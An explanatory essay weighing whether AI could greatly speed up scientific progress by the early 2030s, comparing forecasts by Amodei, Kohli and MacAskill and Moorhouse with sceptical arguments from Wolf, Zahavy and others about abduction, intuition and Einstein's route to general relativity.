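# Whether AI can greatly accelerate science by the early 2030s, and whether deep insight needs human intuition

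## What the disagreement is about

AI developers, working scientists and economists disagree about whether AI can greatly speed up scientific progress. Two essays gave the dispute most of its vocabulary. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, forecast a "compressed 21st century" in which AI systems more capable than Nobel laureates would bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, replied in *The Einstein AI model* (March 2025) that current methods would produce "a country of yes-men on servers" that could answer questions but not ask the ones that overturn a field's accepted ideas.

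### Three questions and three positions

People who debate this usually treat three separate questions as one. Can AI produce deep insight, meaning a new concept, principle or explanation that changes which questions researchers in a field ask? Does a lack of deep insight limit scientific progress, or do experiments, data and institutions limit it? And will any effect show in the early 2030s (2030 to 2033)?

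Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. Even if AI never has a deep insight, it could still speed up a field that has a long backlog of well-posed problems and too few people to work through them. Particle physicists, as Amodei points out, already have plenty of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them, so thousands of new theories from AI might not help them much.

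Amodei and Wolf both think that a small number of breakthroughs accounts for most of what science achieves in a century, so both treat insight as the scarce resource. They disagree about whether AI can supply it. Wolf thinks that today's models fill gaps in existing knowledge but do not challenge it. Others who reach a similar conclusion say that AI lacks human intuition.

Another group doubts the premise that Amodei and Wolf share, and holds that experiments and institutions limit how fast science moves, however clever the AI is. They see the dispute as being about what holds science back, which an AI with Einstein's gifts would not settle. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that the limit comes from the research tasks AI cannot take over. In *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan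 and Sayash Kapoor argue that it comes from how science rewards and filters research.

The forecast of a large acceleration by the early 2030s requires the most assumptions. AI has to supply the insight, insight has to be the main limit, and both have to be true soon. Amodei counted his 5 to 10 years from the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, not from the day he wrote, and he thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. If it arrives at the end of 2026, the period would end between 2031 and 2036. His forecast could therefore be on course in 2033 with much of the century of progress he predicted still to come. By then, though, people should be able to observe a rate of discovery far above the old one.

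### What counts as acceleration

Acceleration is the ratio of the rate of scientific progress with AI to the rate expected without it. Amodei's figures amount to roughly a tenfold acceleration, or a century's progress in a decade. Both rates are hard to measure. Nobody can observe the science that would have happened without AI, so the rate without it is always an extrapolation. The rate with AI depends on what one counts as progress.

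Papers are the easiest thing to count and probably the worst. The number published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, Narayanan and Kapoor write, while progress held steady or slowed on every measure they could find. AI can push the count up further without any change in what people know. The newsletter Programmable Mutter, in *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, describes research by James Evans and co-authors in which scientists who used AI wrote many more papers, on a narrower set of questions. (These are associations. Productive scientists may simply have taken up AI sooner.)

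Counting solved problems is a better measure, since a solution is a definite event. But the count includes only problems that somebody has already posed, so it misses discoveries that nobody had thought to look for. It will also tend to be highest in fields like mathematics, where a solution doesn't require a laboratory.

Landmark discoveries come closest to what Amodei and Wolf have in mind, but recognizing them takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an analysis by the economist Matt Clancy, which found that 90% of the work that won Nobel Prizes in 1970 had appeared in the preceding twenty years. By 2015, that share had fallen to 50%. Either great discoveries have become rarer or recognition takes longer. If recognition takes longer, a count of the landmark discoveries made from 2030 to 2033 will be of little use before the 2050s.

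Gains in economic productivity come later still, because a discovery raises productivity only after someone uses it to build a product or change a process. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor also use, found that the number of researchers has grown exponentially while economic growth has stayed flat or declined. If that pattern holds, using AI to multiply research effort tenfold would raise growth much less than tenfold.

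How much AI accelerates science also depends on how broadly the outcome is defined. In Jones's model, it can be as narrow as the structure of one protein or as broad as human longevity. *Quo Vadis?*, Petr Jedlička's 2026 survey of AI in science, reports that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, cut work that had taken months or years to minutes. That makes this one step thousands of times faster. A new cancer drug may need the protein's structure, but it also needs a compound that disrupts the disease without doing too much harm, and then tests in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold therefore speeds up drug development as a whole far less. Jones expects the gap between fields to be just as wide. Very capable AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, but only modestly in drug development or particle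 physics.

### Answering a question and changing the questions

Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory of gravitation predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed that an unseen eighth planet was pulling on it, and observers soon found Neptune. The philosopher Igor Douven presents the episode as a model of explanatory reasoning in *Abduction* (2011), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Adams and Leverrier's answer was brilliant, but astronomers were already asking why Uranus strayed, and the answer left Newton's theory unchanged.

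Before the middle of the twentieth century, geologists tried to explain mountains by the cooling of the Earth. Narayanan and Kapoor think no number of further papers in that tradition would have brought as much progress as plate tectonics, the theory that the continents move. Once geologists accepted the theory, they could ask new questions, such as where the plates meet and what drives them.

Both kinds of advance can start from much the same evidence. Mercury's orbit also strayed slightly from its predicted path, and astronomers again proposed a hidden planet. They named it Vulcan, but it did not exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's account of gravity, explained the orbit in 1915. Astronomers could not tell from the orbital data alone which kind of answer they needed.

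### Intuition and abduction

Intuition is judgement that a person reaches without being able to state the steps, such as a sense of which idea will work. The term describes how someone arrives at an idea, while "deep insight" describes what the idea does to a field, so a person or a machine might in principle have one without the other. Einstein argued that physics needs intuition because no logical path leads from experience to first principles, only an intuitive jump. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that people often call this jump abduction.

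The term "abduction" comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who set it beside the two more familiar kinds of inference, deduction and induction. Suppose Anna always leaves her dishes out when she eats at night. A housemate who knows this and hears her eating at midnight can deduce that there will be dishes on the table in the morning. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. A housemate who does not know Anna's habit, but has found dishes on the table after each of twenty nights when she ate late, can infer it by induction, which generalises from repeated cases.

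Abduction starts from a puzzling observation. For example, a guest comes down in the morning to find a plate, some breadcrumbs and an empty milk carton, and guesses that somebody got up for a snack. A single observation is enough to prompt the guess, but the guess may be wrong. Douven notes of a very similar scene that a burglar could have stopped to eat.

Peirce used "abduction" to mean "the process of forming explanatory hypotheses", and he thought it the only kind of inference that introduces a new idea. Philosophers today mostly use the word for a later step, judging which of several explanations is best. Peirce's sense is the one at issue for AI, but Douven's *Peirce on Abduction*, a supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a gap in it. Peirce's scheme is roughly this: a surprising fact turns up; if a certain hypothesis were true, the fact would not be surprising;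 so there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that the hypothesis already appears in the second step, so somebody must have thought of it before the inference began. The scheme describes how a person comes to take an idea seriously, but not where the idea came from.

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models have mastered induction, are rapidly mastering deduction and lack any mechanism for abduction. Whether he is right depends partly on how abduction is defined. In Peirce's sense, the midnight snack and the planet Neptune are both examples of it. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) uses a much stricter definition, under which genuine abduction begins only when "a theory can no longer afford to preserve its existing rules". General relativity meets that standard, but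 Neptune does not. An AI system could therefore meet the looser standard every day without ever meeting the stricter one. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) argues that the debate is hard to settle because there is no shared formal definition of the jump or shared way to measure it.

### How the AI systems work

The AI in this dispute is mostly the large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Wolfgang Pietsch observes in *Nothing New Under the Sun* that its design is strikingly simple compared with what it can do, since it predicts the next word through a vast number of vector and matrix operations. The model is trained on an enormous body of writing. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training procedure compares these predictions with the word that actually follows and slightly adjusts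 the model's billions of parameters so that the right word would have received a slightly higher probability. After a very large number of repetitions, the model has learned grammar, facts and much of the reasoning that people write down, because all of these help it predict the next word. Pietsch classes this process as induction. Training of this kind gives a critic like Wolf reason to suspect that the model will favour received opinion.

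After training a model to imitate text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. The method works best on verifiable tasks, whose answers a computer can check quickly and reliably, such as calculations with known results or software that has to pass a set of tests. A model can be rewarded for a solution that appears nowhere in its training text, which complicates the view that it only imitates. But the method also favours abilities that are easy to score, and there is no quick automatic check for whether a research question deserves ten years of a laboratory's time. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment, improvements in AI increasingly come from refinements made after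 the initial training, and mathematics, programming and the natural sciences are among the areas of greatest progress.

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It breaks a goal into steps, searches the literature, writes and runs code, checks the results and changes its plan. An AI scientist is an agent, or a team of them, that carries out several stages of research with little human direction. Ross King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, uses the term only for systems that link hypothesis, experiment, interpretation and revision. By his definition, AlphaFold is not an AI scientist, however valuable its predictions, because people chose the problem, the data and the measure of success.

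Lean is a programming language in which people and AIs can write mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step. Language models sometimes write proofs that read well but contain a false step, and Lean rejects those. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem is almost certainly true as written, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement captures what mathematicians meant. Lean doesn't check whether the theorem matters or whether anyone understands the proof. Because the check is automatic, it can also supply the scores that reinforcement learning needs, which is probably one reason AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics.

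### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI systems now produce research results themselves, in addition to helping people produce them. They have settled long-open questions in mathematics. Jedlička, surveying the field in August 2026, reports that a general-purpose OpenAI model resolved a problem in combinatorial geometry posed by Paul Erdős. Laboratory results are at an earlier stage, and he lists among them hypotheses that later experiments supported and drug candidates in early clinical trials. King wrote the same month that most scientific AI systems still automate a single task, and that people remain better at distinguishing important questions from merely tractable ones.

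## The case for a large acceleration

Amodei bases his forecast on "powerful AI", which he defines as a system that outdoes Nobel laureates, can work alone for days or weeks, and can do anything a person can do at a computer, including ordering materials and telling laboratory staff which experiments to run. He expects the computers that trained such a system to be able to run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work on separate problems or together on one. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

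To estimate what such a country would do for science, Amodei proposes judging the "marginal returns to intelligence" task by task, an idea he adapts from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and extra intelligence likewise helps a lot with some tasks and hardly at all with others. Returns are low at first where cells grow slowly or data is scarce. He expects them to rise later because clever researchers can find ways around such obstacles, for instance by inventing a test on cultured cells to replace a slow one on live animals.

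He thinks the returns are highest in biology. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing, the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and optogenetics, which makes a neuron fire when light shines on it. He bases his prediction of a compressed century on the expectation that AI will raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold.

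Amodei thinks talent limits the rate of these discoveries, partly because the same few people often make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general. Successful projects were often cheap or began as afterthoughts. And since many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, researchers could pursue them in parallel. Amodei limits his estimate to a tenfold acceleration, and doubts a hundredfold one, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

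Amodei has worked in biology and neuroscience, but these numbers are his impressions. He gives no count to support "one a year" or "more than half", and he calls the tenfold figure a guess. The CRISPR story is better evidence, but it supports a narrower claim, that people could have made at least one great discovery 25 years before they did. Amodei believes that hundreds more are possible now. Past delays can't establish that number, since nobody can list discoveries that haven't been made.

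Amodei's position had changed little by January 2026, when he repeated the definition from 2024 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay is mainly about risk, and in it he warns that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which reported on the essay, added that AI was by then doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI.

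### Google DeepMind's version

Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the science programme at Google DeepMind, predicts that within five years, or by about 2031, AI will have enabled dozens of breakthroughs worthy of a Nobel Prize, if not more (*Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, 2026). He joined the company after Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and head, described AI to him as the ultimate lens for deciphering the nature of reality.

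Kohli's case depends less on genius-level AI than Amodei's does. He still describes current AI as a tool that scientists use, and people choose what it works on. His teams look for "root node" problems, which specialists do not expect ordinary methods to solve within a decade and whose solution would make many later discoveries possible. Two examples are predicting the shapes of proteins and finding stable new materials. For the second, his team's GNoME program predicted 380,000 stable candidates, which Kohli equates to 800 years of scientific progress.

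That figure measures one step, and laboratories still have to make the promising materials and test them. The larger doubt about the forecast is how many root nodes suit the method. Kohli notes that protein folding suited AI because it had a vast space of possible answers, a clear measure of success and decades of experimental data. Dozens of Nobel-level results by 2031 would require either many more problems like that one or AI that can work without some of those features. Kohli expects the second. He describes newer systems that propose hypotheses and plan experiments, and thinks later ones will seek out the data they need.

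### How research effort turns into progress

Unlike Amodei and Kohli, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse offer a formula for how much progress more research would produce. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, they argue that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the research effort that AI could supply multiplies every year. In their view, total effort will rise sharply once AI's contribution rivals that of all human researchers, and technological progress will accelerate as a result.

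How far it follows depends on a rule that links effort to progress. They use a standard one from the economics of growth:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, or existing knowledge, S is research effort, and α is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 0.75, so a hundredfold rise in effort speeds up progress only about thirtyfold. The exponent β (beta) accounts for the easy discoveries coming first. They set it at 2.4, so each time technology doubles, a given amount of effort produces less than a fifth of the percentage growth it did before.

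Economists have strong evidence for the second effect. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) found that the yield per researcher had fallen sharply across a range of industries, products and firms. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the fairly steady doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip over decades. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

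The same work supplies the numbers for the formula, but historical data do not separate λ from β well. Economists therefore assume a value for λ and estimate the β that fits. If λ is 1, meaning that researchers never duplicate each other's work, the estimate of β is 3.1 instead of 2.4.

Suppose that, without AI, research effort grows by 4% a year for a century, close to its average since 1930. Compounded continuously, that multiplies effort about 55-fold. In the formula, technology then advances by 1.25% a year and ends the century about three and a half times as advanced as it began. If effort is the only input, fitting the same 55-fold rise into ten years might seem enough to make a century's progress in that time.

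Compressing a century's smooth 55-fold rise in research effort into ten years would yield only about 36 years of progress, according to the formula, because researchers would spend a tenth as long at each level of effort and so do a tenth of the total work. For progress to run at ten times its normal pace from the first day, effort would have to jump about 21.5-fold at once and then rise another 55-fold, or roughly 1,200-fold in total. The initial jump has to exceed tenfold because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who compound growth once a year, get a total of about 620-fold and conclude that effort would have to about double every year for ten years.

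### Whether AI effort can grow that fast

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their growth figure for AI on two trends. When they wrote, the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let developers run 25 times as many copies of an equally able model each year. The second trend comes partly from better algorithms, which they estimate cut the computation needed to train a model of given quality about threefold a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has a more recent figure for one part of this growth. Its *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

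| What grows | Per year | Over ten years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human research effort | 4% | 1.5-fold | Historical estimate, rounded, from Bloom and colleagues |
| Effort needed for a century's progress in a decade | about 2-fold | 600-fold or more | Calculated from the formula |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | 4 million-fold | Estimated for one year by Epoch AI; the ten-year figure assumes that the pace holds |
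| AI research effort, conservative scenario | 5-fold | 10 million-fold | Assumed by MacAskill and Moorhouse for the decade after AI matches human researchers |
| AI research effort, trends of 2025 | 25-fold | 100 trillion-fold | Extrapolated from estimated trends in computing and cost |

Every AI figure in the table is far above what the formula requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that their conservative scenario would bring more than three hundred years of progress in ten years. Even when they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, the scenario exceeds it by a factor of a thousand. This margin is the strongest part of the case for acceleration, because the conclusion would hold even if the growth rates were badly wrong.

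But the table compares unlike things. Capacity is the number of agents the world's chips could run, and most of those agents will write software or answer customers' questions. More copies also help only with work the model can do. If no existing model can distinguish a promising theory from a dull one, running a million more copies won't help. MacAskill and Moorhouse address this by counting from parity, the point at which AI systems together can do almost all the thinking that research requires. They judge parity likely within two decades and possible well within one.

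Parity is therefore an assumption about the future, and the argument for the early 2030s depends on it more than on any growth rate. The evidence MacAskill and Moorhouse had in 2025 came mostly from tests. In 18 months, models had gone from near-random guessing to outscoring experts with doctorates on one set of hard science questions, and the length of the machine-learning tasks they could complete was doubling about every seven months. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that such tests are tidy and quick to mark, while researchers have to decide what to work on and may wait days for a result.

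While AI contributes much less research effort than people do, even very fast growth in its contribution can be hard to notice in the total. Suppose AI supplies 1% as much useful research effort as people do. A 4.6-fold rise over a year would increase total effort by less than 4%. Two more years at that pace would bring AI's contribution roughly level with the human one. Believers and sceptics of a large acceleration should therefore both expect a slow start, so the early years are poor evidence for either view.

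The growth may also slow. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that a shortage of computing power is likely soon if current trends continue, especially for the long tasks that agents carry out. That would raise the price of the best models. But efficiency may be improving faster than the tenfold a year that MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the ability chosen.

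In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse set out a more serious objection, raised by the economist Phil Trammell, which concerns the formula. Researchers may start with the tasks that can be done in parallel, so adding more researchers helps less and less, until nearly all the remaining work has to be done in sequence. The growth rate would then rise with the logarithm of effort. Under that rule, and ignoring the fact that ideas get harder to find, a ten-million-fold increase in effort would raise technological growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, or about thirteenfold. If effort increased steadily over a decade, growth would average only about seven times its starting rate, which amounts to some 70 years of progress. Accounting for ideas getting harder to find would reduce that further. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that their case no longer seems clear in this version.

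Nobody knows which rule is right for such large increases. Bloom and colleagues' data cover a period when research effort grew a few percent a year, but the argument applies their result to effort that multiplies every year. The choice of rule accounts for the entire difference between three centuries and less than one from the same AI.

Amodei's forecast of a compressed century is about biology and medicine, while MacAskill and Moorhouse's is about average progress across all technology. They think theirs could come true with no progress at all in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation advanced enough.

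### AI that improves AI

If AI systems can do AI research, part of AI's growth comes from their own work. Better algorithms make models more capable or cheaper to run, which increases the research effort available to find still better algorithms. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a software feedback loop. It could continue even if companies stopped adding chips.

Most inventions that help researchers do not set off such a loop. The Xerox 914, a photocopier released in 1959, saved its own designers trips to the library and so must have sped up work on the next copier a little, but the effect died out almost at once. Whether AI sets one off depends on how much each extra unit of research improves efficiency.

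Suppose that AI does all the research on its own software, with a fixed stock of chips, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If each doubling of total research input brings two doublings of efficiency, the next doubling of efficiency takes about eight and a half months and the one after that about six. If it brings only half a doubling, the next two take 24 and 48 months. Efficiency doubles faster each time only if each doubling of total research input brings more than one doubling of efficiency.

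MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates from several areas of software that are mostly above the threshold for a self-sustaining loop. They still give such a loop only about an even chance, because past gains in software came from human researchers who had ever more computing power for their experiments, and a loop that ran on a fixed stock of chips would lack that help. With the loop, they project that AI research effort would grow about 50-fold a year instead of about 12-fold. They think software can improve a great deal before it reaches any ceiling, since by some measures language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does.

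The loop could bring parity sooner, which makes early dates more plausible. But a century of progress in a decade doesn't require the loop, and the conservative scenario leaves it out. The 90% share of programming that Axios reported suggests that Anthropic has automated much of one input to the loop. It doesn't measure how much faster the company improves its models, since writing code is only part of AI research.

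### The answer to the appeal to intuition

In the formula, a unit of research effort has the same value whether a human or an AI supplies it. People who think deep insight needs human intuition will reject that premise. If AI supplies only routine work, even a millionfold increase in that work may never produce a theory of relativity. People who expect a large acceleration have two replies.

The first argument is that intuition is pattern recognition learned from experience, and that machines already have some. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, it chose a move, now famous as "move 37", that went against centuries of human wisdom about the game. The program had learned from a great many games which positions were promising, without anyone programming rules for finding such a move. Kohli aptly calls this kind of skill "something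 akin to machine intuition".

King gives an older example of this. In the 1980s, a program called BACON rediscovered well-known scientific laws from tables of measurements by looking for simple regularities, such as a ratio or product of two quantities that stayed constant. A short list of search rules was enough to do something that looks like inspiration. But people had chosen the quantities for BACON to compare, and King himself says we still don't know how a machine can invent concepts that its designers did not give it. AlphaGo had a similar advantage. The rules of Go settle who has won, so the program could learn from every game which judgements had been good, but science seldom provides that feedback so quickly.

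MacAskill and Moorhouse make the bolder claim that there is "no principled reason" why AI could not surpass the best people in insight, intuition and creativity, just as Einstein and the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan surpassed graduate students who could calculate equally well. They say an AI could spend the equivalent of a million years learning a young branch of mathematics and could be an expert in many fields at once. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks machine intuition is impossible, but it gives no reason to expect such intuition by 2033.

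The second reply is that a large number of adequate researchers may do the work of one genius. If an idea lies within reach for decades, as gene editing with CRISPR did, then finding it depends on somebody trying it, and millions of AI systems working without rest would try many ideas. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, add that human intuition steers scientists towards the possibilities that look promising and leaves most of the others unexplored. AI systems could generate and test many more of them, for example in cosmology, where there are large families of rival theories of gravity.

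Amodei's own evidence counts against this reply. If the same few biologists keep making the great discoveries, the many ordinary biologists have not been an adequate substitute for them. Similarly, in 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, won a game against "the world". Four strong players suggested moves, and tens of thousands of people analysed the positions and voted. Voting may be a poor way to combine talent, and a million copies of one model could cooperate better, but they would also share the same blind spots.

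MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to become more capable as well as more numerous. They note that in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. They leave improvements in capability out of their 25-fold growth rate, so they regard it as an underestimate. Sceptics doubt that these improvements will come, so the argument depends again on the first reply.

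Some who expect a great deal from AI scientists accept the sceptics' point about human intuition. Jimenez and colleagues think that science suffers from a shortage of thinking, which AI can relieve, but they expect people to keep making the conceptual leaps and deciding which questions matter. They say that perhaps the overwhelming majority of papers extend or recombine what scientists already know, and that AI could take over that work at enormous scale.

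## The case that deep insight depends on human intuition

Sceptics who expect people to keep making the conceptual leaps in science disagree about what AI lacks. It could be a willingness to contradict accepted ideas, physical experience of the world, know-how that nobody can write down, or a place in a scientific community. The answer matters for the early 2030s because engineers could supply some of these much sooner than others.

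### Good students and revolutionaries

Wolf begins with his own career. He could predict the exam questions at school, but as a doctoral student he was shocked to discover that he was a mediocre researcher. He could not come up with ideas that were not already in a book, and he found it very hard to question what he had learned. He now suspects that he was no Einstein partly because he was good at school.

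Wolf's argument has three premises. The first is that breakthroughs come from questions that contradict what experts believe. The second is that developers train language models to produce likely text and test them on questions whose answers somebody already knows. The third is that getting better at answering such questions does not eventually make a model good at asking the kind that lead to breakthroughs. If all three are true, bigger models and harder exams will produce better students but no Copernicus, who proposed that the Earth orbits the Sun "despite all his training dataset". Nolan (2025), in *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’*, reports that Wolf told her asking the question is the hard part of science, and that the answer is often quite obvious once somebody has asked it.

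The second premise is too simple. A language model predicts what is likely given the text so far. The likely next sentence puts the Earth at the centre after a page by a loyal follower of Ptolemy, but it may not after a page that lists Ptolemy's failures and asks for alternatives. Developers can also make a model choose less probable words by raising a setting called temperature, and reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, however improbable it was at first. Models can therefore easily produce unlikely ideas, but nearly all of those ideas are bad. Wolf's argument still holds in a narrower form, as a claim about the difficulty of picking out the few good ones. Reinforcement learning offers little help with this, since nobody can score a new question on the day someone asks it.

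The third premise depends on anecdotes. Wolf mentions that a teacher called Edison "addled" and that Einstein failed his first entrance exam for the ETH, the technical university in Zurich. But Einstein took that exam at 16, about two years younger than usual, and did very well in mathematics and physics. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued nearly the opposite of Wolf's premise in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He thought people notice anomalies only if they know the accepted theory well enough to have exact expectations. If he was right, being a good student does not prevent someone from starting a scientific revolution and may be necessary for it.

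Defenders of AI often reply to Wolf that human breakthroughs also recombine existing ideas, and his own examples support this. Aristarchus of Samos proposed a Sun-centred system about eighteen centuries before Copernicus. Wolf admires the nerve it took to assume, in special relativity, that light has the same speed for every observer. But Zahavy recounts that by 1905 the physicists Michelson and Morley had already looked for changes in that speed as the Earth moved and found none.

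Wolf's other example is CRISPR, where researchers put something known to a new use. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, demonstrated their role in bacterial immunity in 2007, and proposed editing genes with them in 2012. Wolf wrongly dates the view of CRISPR as an immune system to the 1980s. The idea of using it to edit genes came about five years after one of the main facts it depended on, which also weakens Amodei's use of the story as evidence that great ideas lie unused for decades.

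Still, recombination only partly explains insight, because someone or something must also choose which concepts to combine. A field with 1,000 established concepts has about half a million possible pairs and 166 million possible triples, and almost none of them are useful.

### Einstein's diagram

Zahavy makes the most detailed case for the sceptical view. He starts from a sketch that Einstein drew in a 1952 letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. A line at the bottom, E, represents sense experience. The axioms, A, are the basic principles of a theory and appear above the line. A curve, J, represents the jump from E up to A. Scientists use logic to derive particular statements, S, from the axioms, and can then check those statements against experience.

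Zahavy classifies the steps using Peirce's three kinds of inference. In his version, abduction can explain a surprising result by proposing either a new case under the existing rules, such as an unseen planet, or a new rule.

He then argues by elimination. Scientists can't deduce axioms, because deduction starts from them, and they can't reach them by induction if there is hardly any relevant data. So a theory formed with little data must have come from abduction. Language models, in his view, are capable only of deduction and induction, so they could not have produced such a theory.

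His test case is general relativity. In 1907 the physicist Johannes Stark asked Einstein to write a review of relativity. The theory then covered only observers moving at constant velocity, and Einstein wanted to extend it to acceleration. He realized that someone falling from a roof feels no gravity, and later called this the happiest thought of his life. Acceleration can also mimic gravity. If a physicist in a closed lift accelerating steadily through empty space lets go of some objects, the floor rushes up to meet them, and to her they all seem to fall at the same rate. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. This is the equivalence principle, and by 1912 he had inferred from it that gravity bends light and slows clocks.

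The rest took Einstein three more years. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, taught him the geometry of curved spaces, and by 1913 they had a candidate very close to the right equations. They rejected it because they wrongly believed it failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein then defended a flawed substitute for two years. In November 1915 he sent the Prussian Academy a paper a week for four weeks. The third explained Mercury's orbit, and the fourth contained the final equations.

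Zahavy concedes that a model searching the literature for contradictions could plausibly have noticed that Newton's absolute time clashes with the theory of electromagnetism. Given Einstein's physical assumptions, he grants, it could plausibly have derived the equations, and it might have caught the mistake of 1913 by dropping assumptions one at a time. But he thinks it could not have come up with the equivalence principle.

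### Can compression explain general relativity?

Many AI researchers hold a theory of discovery that would make Einstein's jump unnecessary. According to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, scientists look for the shortest description of what they observe. In its standard form the idea is a sum:

total length = length of the theory + length of the corrections that recover the data

A better theory shortens the combined description of the theory and the errors it leaves. Zahavy objects that in 1907 there was almost nothing to shorten, because Newton's theory fitted the observations extremely well. Mercury's orbit was the one known anomaly, and a hidden planet would have been a simpler correction than general relativity, which required a whole new geometry. An AI that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. The best-known confirmation of general relativity,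 the bending of starlight near the Sun, came only after Einstein had finished the theory.

But Zahavy's own history contains the materials for a reply. Newton's theory uses mass in two unrelated ways. Inertial mass, mᵢ, is how strongly an object resists a push, and gravitational mass, m_g, is how strongly gravity pulls it. An object in a gravitational field of strength g therefore falls with acceleration

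a = (m_g / mᵢ) × g

Newton's theory doesn't require the ratio of gravitational to inertial mass to be the same for lead and wood, but the physicist Loránd Eötvös had found the two masses equal to about one part in a billion. The theory's predictions are correct here, but the equality is a coincidence in it, and a theory with one kind of mass would be simpler. Einstein called the law that all bodies fall alike "uncommonly peculiar", and said that his happiest thought gave it a deep meaning. This is the kind of surprising fact that Peirce described. Einstein could also draw on Ernst Mach's criticisms of Newton, electromagnetism as a model of a field theory, and a geometry that mathematicians had developed in the previous century.

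Zahavy anticipates part of this and answers that simplicity is often visible only afterwards, and that Einstein tried and abandoned equations more complicated than Newton's along the way. This is a good objection to a search that accepts only immediate improvements, but a weaker one to compression as a goal, because a search that looks far enough ahead can accept equations that are temporarily worse. Nobody has shown, though, that a search using a practical amount of computation could have looked far enough ahead in 1907.

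General relativity is also an unusual case. Max Planck's idea of energy quanta was at least as revolutionary, and it began with data. He reached it in 1900 while trying to justify a formula he had fitted to measurements of radiation from hot bodies.

### Does insight need a body?

Einstein said that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking. Zahavy takes this seriously and believes that Einstein reached the equivalence principle by simulating what an observer would feel. He argues that a language model can't do the same because it handles the language of physics without any contact with the things the words describe. He proposes using a world model, a program that simulates an environment and responds to actions within it. A program that only generates video may show an apple falling because apples in its training videos usually fell. To repeat Einstein's thought experiment, an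 AI would need to cut the cable of a simulated lift and see what followed. Google DeepMind, Zahavy's employer, already offers an early world model called Genie for generating and exploring interactive worlds.

Imagining the lift probably gave Einstein no information he lacked. Newton's mechanics already predicts how every object in it will move. Newton even states in a corollary in the *Principia* that bodies which all undergo the same acceleration in the same direction move relative to one another as they would without it. Someone who had never felt a fall could therefore work out what the physicist in the lift would see. Einstein's contribution was deciding to treat this likeness as a law of nature that also covers light and clocks. Physical imagination may well have made that decision feel natural to him. But a world model that simulated the lift would still leave the decision to be made,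 so Zahavy's remedy might not supply what he argues is missing.

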